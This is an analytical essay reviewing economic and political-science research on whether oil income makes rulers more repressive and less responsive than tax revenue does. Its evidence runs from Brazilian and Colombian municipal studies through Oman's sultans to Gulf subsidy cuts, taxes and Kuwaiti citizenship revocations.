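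Rents per person largely avoid this problem, but the results for rents are less robust than those for fuel exporters. When DeMeritt and Young allowed for the possibility that the Middle East and North Africa are more repressive than other regions, fuel exporters still had significantly more abuse on all three measures they tried, while rents had a significant effect on only one. Exporters were also more likely to commit each of the four abuses, whereas higher rents predicted killing and torture but not disappearance or political imprisonment.

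Civil conflict could explain some of the violence. In *Do Giant Oilfield Discoveries Fuel Internal Armed Conflicts?*, Lei and Michaels studied discoveries since 1946 and found that giant oilfields raised the incidence of internal armed conflict by 5 to 8 percentage points, with especially large increases in countries that had experienced a conflict or coup in the previous decade. A government fighting rebels over an oilfield may torture prisoners regardless of how much it depends on taxes. DeMeritt and Young's result held when they controlled for war, riots, assassinations and guerrilla attacks. But they recorded only whether there was a war, not how large it was, and a government is likely to kill more people in a larger war.

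It isn't certain that oil causes conflict. Masi and Ricciuti cite work by Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui, who found little robust evidence that oil discoveries lead to political violence. Duodu found no systematic rise in total organised conflict in petroleum areas during the boom.

Regime type is a less likely explanation. Dictatorships repress more than democracies and are more common among oil states, but DeMeritt and Young controlled for democracy in several ways, and fuel exporters remained more repressive each time. Controlling for democracy may even understate oil's effect, because if oil keeps dictators in power and dictators torture more people, some of that torture results from oil.

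Controlling for income creates the opposite bias. Richer countries repress less, and oil makes countries richer, so Herb and Paine's objection applies here as it does to schools. Oil states may repress more than equally rich countries, but no more than they would have without oil. It isn't clear which of the two biases is larger.

### Is it really about taxes?

If oil does increase repression, it might do so by funding it rather than by freeing rulers from worrying about taxpayers. DeMeritt and Young measured oil but not how much each ruler depended on taxes. In his 2001 article, Ross found that countries with larger oil exports spent more of their national income on the military, although they didn't employ a larger share of the workforce as soldiers. He also found that ethnic tensions did not explain the link between oil and authoritarian rule. Cotet and Tsui likewise found that oil discoveries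 raised military spending in nondemocratic countries.

If resource income makes rulers more repressive because they no longer need taxpayers, then any income from outside the country should have a similar effect. DeMeritt and Young point out that the evidence on foreign aid, loans and trade is mixed, with some studies finding that such income increases repression and others that it reduces it. They suggest that aid differs from oil because a donor can attach conditions or stop paying, so a ruler who depends on aid must satisfy donors instead of taxpayers.

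Who buys the oil may matter too. *A Chinese Resource Curse?* (Bader and Daxecker 2015) compares countries that depended on exporting oil to China with those that depended on exporting it to the United States. It argues that dependence on the United States was worse for human rights, although critics often accuse China of ignoring human rights in the countries that supply its oil. A theory concerned only with whether citizens supply the ruler's revenue can't explain this difference, because the money comes from abroad in both cases. The relationship with the buyer, or something about the countries that sell to each, must also matter.

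The evidence is strongest that oil helps autocrats stay in power, at least for the period since governments took control of oil profits. Researchers have found this effect with several methods, including some that avoid the problem of controlling for income. The evidence on repression is weaker. It points fairly consistently towards more abuse in fuel-exporting states, but the size of the effect and the reason for it are uncertain. The claim that oil makes governments provide less has the weakest support because it depends heavily on comparing oil states with countries that became rich in other ways.

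## Do governments serve people better when they tax them?

Countries with oil differ from other countries in so many ways that it is hard to tell whether their governments spend oil money worse than they would spend tax money. Towns in the same country are easier to compare because they share a constitution, courts, electoral rules and much of their history. Their governments also have the same duties, so researchers can use the same measures in every town, such as the number of classrooms or the quality of the water.

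National rules also sometimes give one town more money than another for reasons unrelated to how well its mayor governs. But a study of windfalls alone can't show whether governments use tax revenue better, because a mayor who wastes oil money may be corrupt or incompetent enough to waste any money. Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, argues that researchers therefore need to know what the same kind of government does with tax revenue.

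### Money from outside

In *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, Caselli and Michaels (2013) compared Brazilian municipalities with different amounts of oil output. Those with more oil had higher revenues, mainly because of royalties from the oil company Petrobras, and reported spending correspondingly more on public goods and services. But household surveys and administrative records showed that social transfers, public services, infrastructure and household incomes rose by less than the reported spending implied, if they rose at all.

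Some of the missing money may have been stolen. In a 2009 version of the study, Caselli and Michaels used news reports and federal police data and found more allegations of illegal activity involving mayors where oil output was very large. Allegations aren't convictions, and journalists and police may look harder at towns with a lot of money.

*The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) has a cleaner test. Brazil's federal government gives each municipality a transfer that depends on its population, and the amount jumps at certain thresholds, the first at 10,188 inhabitants. A town of 10,100 people and one of 10,300 should be alike in most ways, but the larger one gets noticeably more money per person. The paper compares towns just below and just above such thresholds, a method called a regression discontinuity design.

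Brollo and her co-authors measured corruption using reports from federal auditors, who since 2003 have inspected municipalities picked by public lottery. Larger transfers increased corruption and reduced the average education of candidates for mayor. Gadenne (2016), in *Tax Me, But Spend Wisely?*, calculates from their results that an extra 18.5 reais per inhabitant at the first four thresholds went with a 14 per cent rise in a broad measure of corruption and a 33 per cent rise in a narrow one.

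Larger transfers made incumbents more likely to win re-election even when they took more for themselves, according to Todesco's *More Transfers, More Corruption*, an article from the university where the four economists worked. The economists' explanation is that a mayor with more money can steal some of it and still provide enough to satisfy voters. The chance to steal then attracts worse candidates.

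### The same sum from taxpayers

Gadenne compared these transfers with local taxes, using a programme that began in 1998. A state development bank lent Brazilian municipalities money to update their tax registers, recover arrears and make taxes easier to pay. The programme enrolled 339 municipalities between 1999 and 2009.

The municipalities had volunteered, so their mayors might have been unusually keen to improve schools. But after applying, they waited from a couple of months to four years for their first loan, largely because of backlogs at the banks handling the applications. If keen mayors explained the results, improvements should have begun when the municipalities applied. Gadenne found that nothing changed until the loans arrived.

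The programme raised local tax revenue by about 10 reais per inhabitant a year, or 10 per cent. The number of classrooms in municipal schools rose by 4 to 5 per cent, and school equipment improved somewhat, mainly computers, televisions, science laboratories and internet connections. Federal transfers rose by a similar amount at the population thresholds, 12 to 14 reais per inhabitant, but had no effect on classrooms or equipment. Mayors had the same legal freedom in spending both kinds of money.

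Gadenne's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the new tax money went to schools. The participating municipalities spent 28 per cent of their revenue of 450 reais per inhabitant on education, and had 9.2 classrooms per thousand school-age children. That is 0.28 × 450 / 9.2 = 13.7 reais of education spending per inhabitant for each classroom per thousand children. The programme added between 0.32 and 0.45 of a classroom per thousand children, which at that rate would cost about 4 to 6 of the 10 extra reais per inhabitant, compared with 2.8 if education had received its usual share.

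The municipalities that joined the programme were richer and larger than those near most of the population thresholds, and they might have spent extra money better. Gadenne checked this by looking only at those that joined and also received transfers under the population rule. Transfers did not improve schools there either, though the sample was much smaller.

Taxation had narrow benefits in this study. Neither taxes nor transfers clearly increased the number of municipal health units, and an apparent small gain in young children's literacy depended on the statistical method. Gadenne found no sign that extra tax revenue increased corruption, but she had too few audits to compare taxes and transfers directly.

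Martínez made a similar comparison in 969 Colombian municipalities between 2005 and 2011. The main local tax is a property tax based on values in an official register. When a national institute revalues the property in a municipality, tax revenue rises sharply. The law calls for a revaluation every five years, but in towns the average gap was 11.4 years. The institute mostly decided which municipality to revalue next, so the timing depended little on what the mayor wanted.

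Martínez used oil royalties as the windfall because they rose and fell with the world oil price, which Colombia is too small to influence. The law required municipalities to spend at least 75 per cent of their royalties on education, health, drinking water and sanitation until they met certain targets, which most had not. Mayors had much more freedom in spending property tax revenue. If the source of the money made no difference, royalties should have improved these services more than taxes did.

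Increases in property tax revenue raised school enrolment, made drinking water cleaner and made it more likely that all poor residents had subsidised health insurance. Equal increases in royalties had effects close to zero, at most a tenth as large. Municipalities recorded nearly all the extra money from both sources as investment in things like buildings and equipment, but only tax revenue led to more schools.

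Mayors may have had a good reason to save some of their oil money, because a high oil price may last only months, while a revaluation raises revenue for years. Martínez found that differences in how quickly municipalities spent the two kinds of money could not explain the results. Municipalities that received royalties had also not improved on any of his measures after seven years, long enough for most large projects to show results.

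Royalties made it more likely that a national watchdog would prosecute the mayor and senior staff, find them guilty and remove them from office. Property taxes appeared to have the opposite effect in the 2016 version of the study, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure. The published version, *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (2025), reports more firmly that higher tax revenue reduces the chance of a disciplinary case against the mayor.

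### When windfalls work

Outside money has sometimes paid for better services. Stephan Litschig and Kevin Morrison studied the same Brazilian transfers in the early 1980s and found that they increased schooling and literacy. Gadenne repeated their analysis for the 2000s and found no such effect, so the different results probably reflect the period, not the method. In the 1980s, municipalities had much less money and more adults who couldn't read. Transfers also rose by far more, by 2.5 per cent of local GDP in rural areas, compared with less than 0.3 per cent in Gadenne's period. A poor government may build schools with the first large sum it gets from any source, but waste a small addition once its budget covers the basics.

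Norway doesn't fit the pattern either. As Martínez reports, Borge and colleagues found that extra revenue made Norwegian municipalities spend less efficiently, but that natural resource income, in this case from hydroelectric power, had a smaller effect than other revenue. This may be because voters can easily find out what their municipality receives and spends.

Evidence from Brazil gives some support to the idea that taxes improve services more than transfers do because people are more aware of taxes. Gadenne found that taxes improved schools significantly more than transfers did in municipalities without a local radio station, but not in those with one. People notice a tax bill unaided, but to work out a federal transfer they need the formula, the population estimate and the size of the national fund. A local radio station might report the amount. Places with radio stations differ in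 other ways too, so this is only suggestive.

The Brazilian transfers also show that citizens can pay taxes without getting better service from the government that spends the money. The federal government funds the transfers from income tax and a tax on manufactured goods, so some of the money that mayors waste comes from their own residents. But residents pay it to the federal government, and few could say how much comes back.

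### Experiments on citizens

Municipal studies measure what governments do, so they can't show directly whether taxes change citizens. Two experiments looked at citizens themselves.

In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) ran an experiment as part of a public awareness campaign with 1,863 people in Indonesia. It varied what participants learned about where their local government's revenue came from and how the government used it. The Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?* gives the main finding as people being more motivated to monitor and punish governments when they pay taxes. Another team later reran the analysis on Paler's data and reproduced seven of eight claims, according to the *Keeping the Public Purse* entry in FORRT's database of such checks. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but the team did not repeat the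 experiment with new people. The campaign also changed what people thought about taxes, not how much they paid.

Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied what happened when a government began to collect a property tax in Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2015 the national government split up the country's provinces, and the province governed from Kananga lost a diamond-rich territory. Its revenue fell by 40 per cent, according to the finance minister. The governor then turned to the property tax, which almost nobody had ever paid.

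The government agreed to choose at random which neighbourhoods its collectors would visit first. In 2016 the collectors went door to door there, wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked for the tax. Most owners owed about 2 dollars, a day's income for the typical household. In the visited neighbourhoods 11.6 per cent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 per cent in unvisited ones.

The Congo had cancelled its elections, so Weigel could not use votes to measure whether people wanted more of a say. He worked with the provincial government to invite residents to public meetings with officials and to give them anonymous forms for rating the government. Attending a meeting or returning a form meant a trip to the city centre, which cost the average participant about a day's household income in fares and lost time.

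In neighbourhoods the collectors did not visit, 16 per cent of people surveyed did at least one of these things. The tax campaign raised this by 5 percentage points, or nearly a third. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the visits, and the effect did not seem to fade with time. People in visited neighbourhoods also came to think the provincial government had more responsibility for public services, collected more revenue and wasted less of it.

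Those who paid were no more likely to take part than those who didn't. Being registered as a taxpayer seemed to matter more than paying, as one would expect if people were bargaining, because someone who hasn't paid yet can still withhold payment. At the meetings, most comments were demands for better services or a more open government in return for future taxes. One resident complained about erosion in the neighbourhood and asked, "so why should we pay?"

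Bargaining can't be the whole explanation, since some people who had already paid also took part. The visits may have persuaded residents that their government was more capable than they had thought, and therefore worth trying to influence. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. The ICTD, a research centre on taxation in poorer countries, points out that many residents were being asked for the tax for the first time and may participate less as they get used to it.

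### Do citizens demand more, or do officials offer more?

Taxation could improve government in two ways. Taxed citizens might demand more, because they feel the money is theirs, know more about it or can refuse to pay. Officials who need taxes might also offer more without anyone demanding it, to persuade people to pay or to help them earn more taxable income. McGuire and Olson's autocrat, for example, builds schools because he collects part of the extra output.

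The evidence for the first is much better. Weigel's and Paler's experiments both support it directly. In Colombia, Martínez found that protests about local public services became more likely as property tax revenue rose and less likely as royalties rose, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The municipal studies fit either explanation, though the Colombian results are harder to explain by what officials hoped to gain. A Brazilian mayor who has just invested in tax collection might build schools because voters are angrier, or because he hopes to attract families who will pay more tax. Gadenne had no data on what citizens demanded. Colombian mayors serve a single four-year term and cannot run again, so they have little to gain from a larger tax base in ten years' time. The national institute also raised the property values, so mayors did not have to offer residents anything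 to get the increase.

Governments seem to try harder to collect taxes when they lose other income, as Kananga's did. *Spreading Jam Across the National Toast* (Álvarez, Castañeda and Hofstetter Gascón, 2025) studied a 2012 reform that redistributed Colombia's royalties. Municipalities that lost royalties made more effort to collect taxes, but not enough to replace what they had lost. Those that gained royalties collected less tax.

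But officials who collect more tax do not necessarily offer anything in return. Weigel measured what residents did and believed, not whether the government repaired more roads afterwards. None of these studies isolated how depending on local taxes affects officials' behavior, which would require changing that dependence without changing residents' tax bills or information.

### Mayors and rulers

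A mayor has far less freedom than the ruler of a country. Brazilian mayors face elections, federal police and random audits. In Colombia, a national agency can remove a mayor and bar him from politics. Much of the evidence of corruption exists only because outsiders could investigate. The municipal studies therefore show that windfalls weaken accountability where much of it remains, but not what a ruler would do if he appointed the auditors himself.

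Such a ruler could steal much more than a mayor, but he also has more to lose in an uprising. If the people of an oil town riot, the national government can send police, and the mayor is likely to lose no more than his job and perhaps his freedom. A national ruler could lose the oil, the country and his life, which may give him a reason to spend on people even if he doesn't tax them.

Kananga is closer to the case of an unaccountable ruler because its provincial government was autocratic. But that government agreed to hold the meetings and read the forms, which a ruler who did not want to hear from taxpayers could have refused to do. It also badly needed money because it had lost its diamond revenue, and residents could ask why they should pay to replace it.

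## Why do some rulers with oil income still provide for their people?

Sultan Qaboos of Oman had oil money and hardly needed taxpayers, yet within three years of taking power he had raised the number of schools from 3 to 68. His father had the same oilfields and built almost nothing. Eibl and Hertog compared the two reigns, largely from British diplomatic records, and used the difference to explain why some oil states are generous.

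### Oman's two sultans

When companies discovered oil in Oman in the mid-1960s, it was one of the poorest countries in the region. Most people couldn't read, and there was almost no infrastructure. Sultan Said was obsessed with staying out of debt and typically stalled the few health and education projects he had begun, to the annoyance of his British advisers. Even with oil money, his 1968 budget gave 75 per cent to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education.

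By then he was fighting a rebellion that had begun in 1965 in the southern region of Dhofar. In 1968 the rebels became openly Marxist and set out to take over the whole country and its neighbours, though hunger and oppression mattered more than Marxism to most of the fighters. The rebels' main grievance was that Oman stayed poor while its oil income grew and people in nearby states lived better every year.

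Said thought schools would only make things worse. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. His interior minister disagreed, and his son Qaboos disagreed in private. In 1969 a second revolutionary group began to organise discontented young people in the rest of the country, and that December the British consul general doubted that Said could survive beyond 1971. When the new group attacked the armed forces on the mainland, Qaboos and his British backers decided to act. They deposed Said in July 1970.

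Qaboos ordered schools, clinics and water supplies within days. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of clinics rose from 13 to 29 by 1973. Government spending more than doubled to 46 million rials in 1971, then grew by another 70 per cent in 1972. Over 40 per cent of the 1972 spending went on development.

Oil income let the sultan keep fighting the rebels while also providing for his people. In 1975, after the world oil price had quadrupled, his government spent more than 500 million rials, 45 per cent of it on defence and security. Defence and security spending alone was nearly three times the government's total spending in 1973, yet some 275 million rials remained for other purposes. Diplomats reported that Dhofaris were returning to the sultan's side as early as 1970, and by 1976 he had defeated the rebels.

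Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9, compared with a Middle Eastern average of 32. For Equatorial Guinea, Eibl and Hertog report a fall from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan average of 89. They label the Equatorial Guinea figures infant mortality, which normally counts only deaths in the first year of life, so the true gap between the two countries may be wider. But Equatorial Guinea had no large oil income until the 1990s, so its rulers had little oil money to spend on their people for much of that period.

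Comparing father and son is more informative than comparing countries, because so much else stayed the same. Both sultans wanted to keep the throne and the oil. Said believed that educating his subjects would make them more dangerous, as the pessimistic formal models assume, while Qaboos believed that neglecting them would. In the earlier extension of McGuire and Olson's model, that difference alone raised a ruler's spending on public goods from about 6 to 39.

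But Said faced the same rebels for five years and did nothing for his people. The threat changed Oman's policy by getting him removed, much as war, in Tilly's account, removed the European rulers who neglected it. So character did matter, at least in how a ruler read his situation. A threatened ruler may still refuse to provide for his people, but he is then less likely to stay in power.

### When welfare is worth buying

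Eibl and Hertog accept that rulers with oil will mostly neglect their people in quiet times. They argue that this changes when rulers face a center-seeking threat, an organised mass movement that aims to take over the central government. Such a movement needs popular support, which welfare can reduce.

Welfare is much less useful against other threats. A ruler can deal with a rival general by giving him a ministry. Riots may die down before a new clinic opens. Separatists usually want self-rule, which better schools don't provide, and governments often punish their regions by withdrawing services. In 2004 a group of foreign mercenaries plotted to overthrow Teodoro Obiang, the president of Equatorial Guinea, and spending on child health would not have deterred them.

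The argument fits Ali and Elbadawi's model, in which a ruler spends only as much on people as they could expect to gain from a revolt. If people can't organise, a revolt has almost no chance of succeeding and he can ignore them, however much oil he has. A serious movement raises that chance, so he has to spend more.

A ruler without oil may face the same movement and have the same reason to spend. But he has to pay for teachers with money he needs for soldiers, or tax an elite whose support he needs, so he is more likely to rely on force. A ruler with oil can afford both teachers and soldiers. Eibl and Hertog found that repression rose after these threats in every group of countries they studied, including those where welfare improved, so generous spending in an oil state doesn't mean that the government has stopped repressing people.

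### The test across countries

Oman could be a special case. British advisers strongly influenced its government, and a family quarrel helped bring Qaboos to power. Every Arabian oil monarchy also eventually faced revolutionary movements, so there is no unthreatened neighbour to compare it with. Eibl and Hertog therefore tested their argument on countries around the world, using data from 1950 onwards.

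They used V-Dem's ratings of "anti-system movements", which run from 0 to 4, and counted a country as threatened if it scored at least 3, which V-Dem describes as a substantial threat to the regime. They classed leftist, rightist and religious movements as center-seeking, and put separatist movements in a separate category. They classed a country as oil-rich if it consistently received at least 500 dollars of oil rents per person.

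Their main method, generalized synthetic control, estimates what would have happened in each threatened country without the threat. It assumes that an outcome such as secondary school enrolment follows

Yᵢₜ = δᵢₜTᵢₜ + βxᵢₜ + λᵢfₜ + εᵢₜ.

Y is enrolment in country i in year t, and T is 0 before the threat begins and 1 afterwards. x covers measurable factors such as income, oil rents and war. f stands for unmeasured trends that many countries share, λ for how strongly each country follows them, and ε for chance. The method estimates the shared trends from unthreatened countries and λ from the threatened country's own past, then projects that country's enrolment forward. The gap between projected and actual enrolment is δ, the estimated effect of the threat.

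The table gives the average effect over the 15 years after a threat began. Enrolment is in percentage points. The two equality measures run from 0 to 4, and higher scores mean fewer people go without decent health care or basic schooling.

| | Center-seeking, oil-rich | Center-seeking, oil-poor | Separatist, oil-rich | Separatist, oil-poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary enrolment | +15.0 | no clear change | no clear change | −5.5 |
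| Primary enrolment | +9.7 | −5.9 | −8.9 | +11.5 |
| Equality in health care | +0.25 | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Equality in education | +0.22 | no clear change | +0.36 | −0.12 |
| Threatened countries in the secondary enrolment test | 9 | 13 | 4 | 6 |

Only the first column is positive throughout, as the theory predicts. The 15-point rise in secondary enrolment is large. The pattern also held when Eibl and Hertog left out the Middle East and North Africa. In case rulers were copying their neighbours, they also tested only the first country in each region to face a given kind of threat, and the pattern held there too.

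The 15-point gain is based on only nine countries, though. Most of the comparison countries had no oil, so some of the gain might have come from oil money that arrived at about the same time as the rebels. The model controls for oil rents, which should remove part of this problem. Oil states with separatist movements saw no clear rise in secondary enrolment, which also counts against the oil-money explanation, but there were only four of those states.

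A second method, which compares changes in threatened and unthreatened countries and lets the effect vary with the amount of oil, gave broadly similar results for center-seeking threats. For a country with rents of 8,000 dollars per person, its coefficients imply that secondary enrolment rises by about 8 points, instead of 15, after a center-seeking threat and by about 9 points after a separatist one. Eibl and Hertog acknowledge the separatist result, which is marginally significant, as a possible exception. It matters because they consider secondary enrolment the stronger test of schooling, and here the difference the theory predicts between the two kinds of threat disappears.

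They concede other limits. Bad services may cause revolutionary movements, so the threats are not random, although threatened countries had been following similar trends to the others beforehand. The results hold for leftist movements, which make up most of the center-seeking cases, but not for the small mixed group of religious and fascist ones, perhaps because only movements that demand redistribution get it. Income from other minerals and foreign aid didn't have the same effect as oil income. Historical data on spending are patchy, so the main tests measure how people fared rather than what rulers decided.

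They also did not test the other half of the theory, that unthreatened oil rulers neglect their people. Equatorial Guinea fits this claim but may not be typical. Of the eleven developing countries with the highest resource rents per person around 2011, it was the only one that had not given its citizens government jobs on a large scale. Rulers with very high rents normally seem to share some of them. Either nearly all these rulers had been frightened at some point, or something less than an organised revolutionary movement is enough to make a very rich ruler share a little.

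### Norway

When companies found the Ekofisk oilfield in 1969, no revolutionary movement threatened Norway, but the politicians who would decide how to use the oil money could lose office at the next election. The country had had a parliament since 1814, governments that answered to it since 1884, and votes for all men and women since 1913. It had also set up a national insurance scheme two years before the discovery.

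Norway's government taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent and puts its petroleum income into a fund that invests abroad. Under a guideline that parliament adopted in 2001, governments should spend only the fund's expected real return, which they now put at 3 per cent a year.

Selectorate theory would broadly predict that Norway's government still provides for its people, because a prime minister there needs the support of parties that win millions of votes, and oil did not reduce that number. The timing also mattered. When Norway found oil in 1969, its courts, press and civil service were already well established, and no party could have used the oil money to free itself from elections.

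Norway is a poor test of what happens when a government stops needing its people, because its government has always needed them. Most adults work and pay tax. The country's oil fund covers perhaps a fifth to a quarter of public spending, and taxpayers outside the oil sector provide most of the rest. Institutions that predate oil might protect people much less well if oil paid for all public spending.

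The Norwegian case also does not explain where such institutions come from. Eibl and Hertog cite research finding that fear of the left pushed European elites towards welfare policies before the Second World War, and Norway's Labour Party belonged to the Communist International for a few years after 1919. Such institutions may partly be a legacy of earlier threats, as in Tilly's account of European parliaments.

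### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

In Norway, largely the same people do the work, pay the taxes and receive the benefits. In the Gulf monarchies, foreigners do most of the work in private firms, while citizens mostly hold government jobs or none. Around 2010, countries with very high oil rents had, on average, more than two citizens working for the government for each one in a private company. Most other countries have four or five private employees for each public one. Many of the Gulf's government jobs exist to give citizens employment rather than to get necessary work done.

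Citizens get secure, well-paid jobs, cheap fuel and electricity, and free schools and hospitals. Migrants have few formal rights, the state can send them home, and those with low skills earn little. If being needed for their labour protected people, one would expect the migrants to do better than the citizens.

A reform in the United Arab Emirates helps to explain why migrants have gained so little from being needed. Until 2011, a migrant whose contract had ended generally had to leave the country unless his employer gave him written permission to move to another firm. The reform let a new employer renew his visa without that permission. Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2016), in *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets*, found that the earnings of migrants already in the country rose, by 10 per cent according to a summary by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. Fewer of these migrants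 left the country, so more stayed with their firms even though more also changed jobs.

After the reform, workers could leave for a rival firm nearby, although the firms needed them no more than before. Naidu and colleagues describe the earlier situation as monopsony, in which an employer can pay people less than their work is worth because they have nowhere else to work.

The reform did less for people who had not yet arrived, as firms wanted fewer new migrants and paid them less. As with the loyalty norm, people who are easy to replace get little. Gulf employers need migrants but rarely a particular one, because they can recruit from a very large pool of people in South Asia and elsewhere, many of whom would earn even less at home.

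The Gulf therefore counts against the claim that people are safe as long as rulers need their labour. Labour gives people leverage when they can withhold it, when others can't easily replace them, and when the ruler can't expel them for withholding it. European workers who won concessions in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries had more of these advantages than a Nepali builder in Doha has. Labour can still give workers some leverage in the Gulf, since the 2011 reform raised pay by strengthening that leverage.

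Gulf rulers still need their citizens not to revolt, so their welfare spending doesn't show that people do well when they aren't needed for anything. Citizens live there permanently, share languages, mosques and family ties, and, unlike foreign workers, can't be sent away when a contract ends. They also staff much of the state, including the security forces. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers provide services such as hospitals to prevent revolt.

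### Who counts as a citizen

Another possible explanation is that Gulf citizens receive welfare simply because they are members of the nation. The oil belongs to the nation, and both rulers and citizens may regard a share of it as a citizen's right. This would explain why benefits go to a retired Kuwaiti but not to an Egyptian engineer who has worked in Kuwait for thirty years.

National membership determines who is eligible for a ruler's generosity, but it can't explain that generosity by itself. Omanis were just as Omani under Said, who provided little for them, and the people Obiang neglects are citizens of Equatorial Guinea. Membership also depends on a government continuing to recognise it.

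Kuwait's government has been revoking citizenship. According to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*, a count of official decrees had reached 71,059 revocations by 15 April 2026, equal to 4.6 per cent of the citizen population. An anonymous Kuwaiti academic put the total at 250,000 to 300,000 including dependants, though that figure is much less certain. The government says it is revoking the citizenship of people who obtained it by fraud or hold a second nationality. Yet nearly 32,000 of those who lost it were foreign-born wives of Kuwaitis, who had given up their original nationalities to become citizens legally.

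Semafor's *Kuwait plans new citizenship law following crackdown* (2026) reports that the interior minister gave preventing abuse of the benefits that come with citizenship as one reason the reform was necessary. If Kuwait has fewer citizens, fewer people have a claim on its oil.

Kuwait's history suggests that rulers have widened or narrowed membership partly according to whom they needed. In the 1960s and 1970s a prince who wanted to become ruler had to win over the elected assembly, so he had large numbers of Bedouin reclassified as citizens with full political rights. Bedouin rose from 21 per cent of voters in 1963 to 45 per cent in 1975. After Iraq's invasion in 1990, leading members of the ruling family extended political rights to many more people because they believed this would win the country support abroad in another crisis.

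The present emir started to revoke citizenships on a large scale in 2024, the year he dissolved the assembly. The weekly announcements of revocations stopped in February 2026, when war with Iran began and missiles and drones fell on the country. Days after a ceasefire in April, the government revoked the citizenship of more than 2,000 people. This timing is what one would expect if citizenship were safest when the ruler needed people for some other reason. The timing alone doesn't establish his motives, though, because he had complained about the naturalisation of outsiders since his first days in office.

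### Taxes without representation

Since the oil price collapsed in 2014, Gulf governments have cut subsidies and introduced taxes. If taxation leads citizens to demand a say in government, and rulers to grant it, some sign of this should have appeared by now.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates introduced a 5 per cent value-added tax in 2018. Bahrain followed in 2019 and Oman in 2021, and the Saudi government raised its rate to 15 per cent during the pandemic. Krane's *Subsidy Reform and Tax Increases in the Rentier Middle East* counts at least nine governments in the region that have partly withdrawn subsidies on fuel, electricity or water. Many scholars had described cheap energy as a right that rulers granted in return for obedience, and expected the bargain to collapse if rulers took the subsidies away.

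Cuts to energy subsidies prompted angry posts on social media, and Omanis picketed the oil ministry after petrol prices rose. The online magazine Responsible Statecraft (2020) reported some popular resistance in Bahrain and Kuwait but no sustained mobilisation. In a later paper, summarised in Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds*, Krane concludes that citizens have largely accepted their losses without demanding democracy. He suggests that subsidies are better understood as customary privileges, which rulers can trim or swap for others.

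Krane notes that most of the affected governments also responded to complaints with more repression, so we can't judge how content people were from their silence. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) drew on surveys in Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar to argue that rulers can keep people quiet by emphasising threats and their own ability to provide security, which costs less than welfare. If so, rulers can use fear in place of some welfare.

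Survey experiments suggest that citizens don't object to taxes as such. *Public Acceptance of Taxation in Qatar* found that Qataris cared more about keeping existing benefits than about avoiding new charges, even when the final cost to the state might be the same. In *Refinancing the Rentier State*, Gengler, Shockley and Ewers (2019) asked Qataris to choose between different subsidies and kinds of spending. Benefits open to every citizen mattered more to them than private patronage. *Taxes in the Time of Revolution* (2024) reports an experiment with 9,721 Algerians during the mass protests there. Learning about fuel subsidies and low taxes improved their opinion of the government but didn't make them more willing to forgo protest.

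Oman plans to go further than its neighbours by taxing personal income from January 2028. The rate will be 5 per cent on income above 42,000 rials (about 109,000 dollars) a year, for both citizens and foreigners (Al-Farsi 2026, *The Personal Income Tax Law*). A resident who earns 60,000 rials and deducts 8,000 for school fees and a parent's medical bills would owe 500 rials, less than 1 per cent of his income.

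Oman's personal income tax will be a weak test of whether taxation brings representation. AGSI's *The Taxman Cometh to the Gulf* reports that the government expects 99 per cent of the population to pay nothing and the tax to raise less than 0.5 per cent of GDP. Employers will deduct most of it from salaries, so those who pay may not notice it much. The richest 1 per cent are also the people most likely to have access to ministers already. ORF Middle East's *Oman's Personal Income Tax* interprets the tax mainly as a signal to creditors that the government is serious about its finances, and warns that Oman could still postpone or cancel it because of the war.

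So far no Gulf ruler has given citizens significantly more power in exchange for taxes. Kuwait is the most awkward case for the theory because it had the strongest elected assembly in the Gulf for decades while oil paid for nearly everything. It still has neither VAT nor a personal income tax. But in May 2024 the emir suspended the assembly for up to four years, and IMI Daily's *Kuwait Bars All Naturalized Citizens From Voting or Holding Parliamentary Office* notes that the government has not called an election. Semafor's *Kuwait continues to tighten citizenship rules* (2026) reported that new rules in August 2026 took away naturalised citizens' right to vote in assembly elections.

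Taxes had little to do with why the assembly lasted so long or why it ended. Levi and Tilly were writing about rulers who got most of their revenue from taxpayers and often had to negotiate for it, so this doesn't refute them. A Saudi shopper, by contrast, pays VAT a few riyals at a time and can't easily withhold it. The Gulf reforms show that modest taxes don't produce representation within a decade when the government still gets most of its income from oil and is ready to arrest its critics.

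### After the threat has gone

Oman's leftist movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government has continued to provide generous public services since. If Qaboos had built clinics only to defeat the rebels, he could have stopped paying for them in 1976.

Eibl and Hertog explain this by lock-in. Once people rely on a school or a pension, taking it away gives them a common grievance and an obvious occasion to organise. Withdrawing welfare that ended one movement could therefore start another. Rulers may also come to take pride in the welfare they provide, or never reconsider it while there is enough money. When protests broke out in Oman in 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 new jobs, so four decades after the coup he evidently still saw material benefits as a way to contain unrest.

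Lock-in of this kind is a continuing threat to the ruler. It works only as long as people could organise if he provoked them, and it protects some benefits better than others. The Gulf governments have raised fuel prices and introduced VAT, but have not closed the hospitals. This fits Gengler and his co-authors' finding about which benefits citizens value. It also fits the fact that a ruler can trim some benefits a little each year but must visibly take others away.

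Threat seems to me the best of the three explanations for why a ruler with oil becomes generous. It accounts for the change in Oman, which oil alone does not, and it has some support elsewhere, though from few countries. Institutions better explain why people can count on the generosity. Norwegians don't have to threaten anyone to keep their pensions, whereas Omanis depend on the sultan still seeing a reason to pay. Membership mostly explains who is included, and in Kuwait it became much less secure once the assembly was gone.

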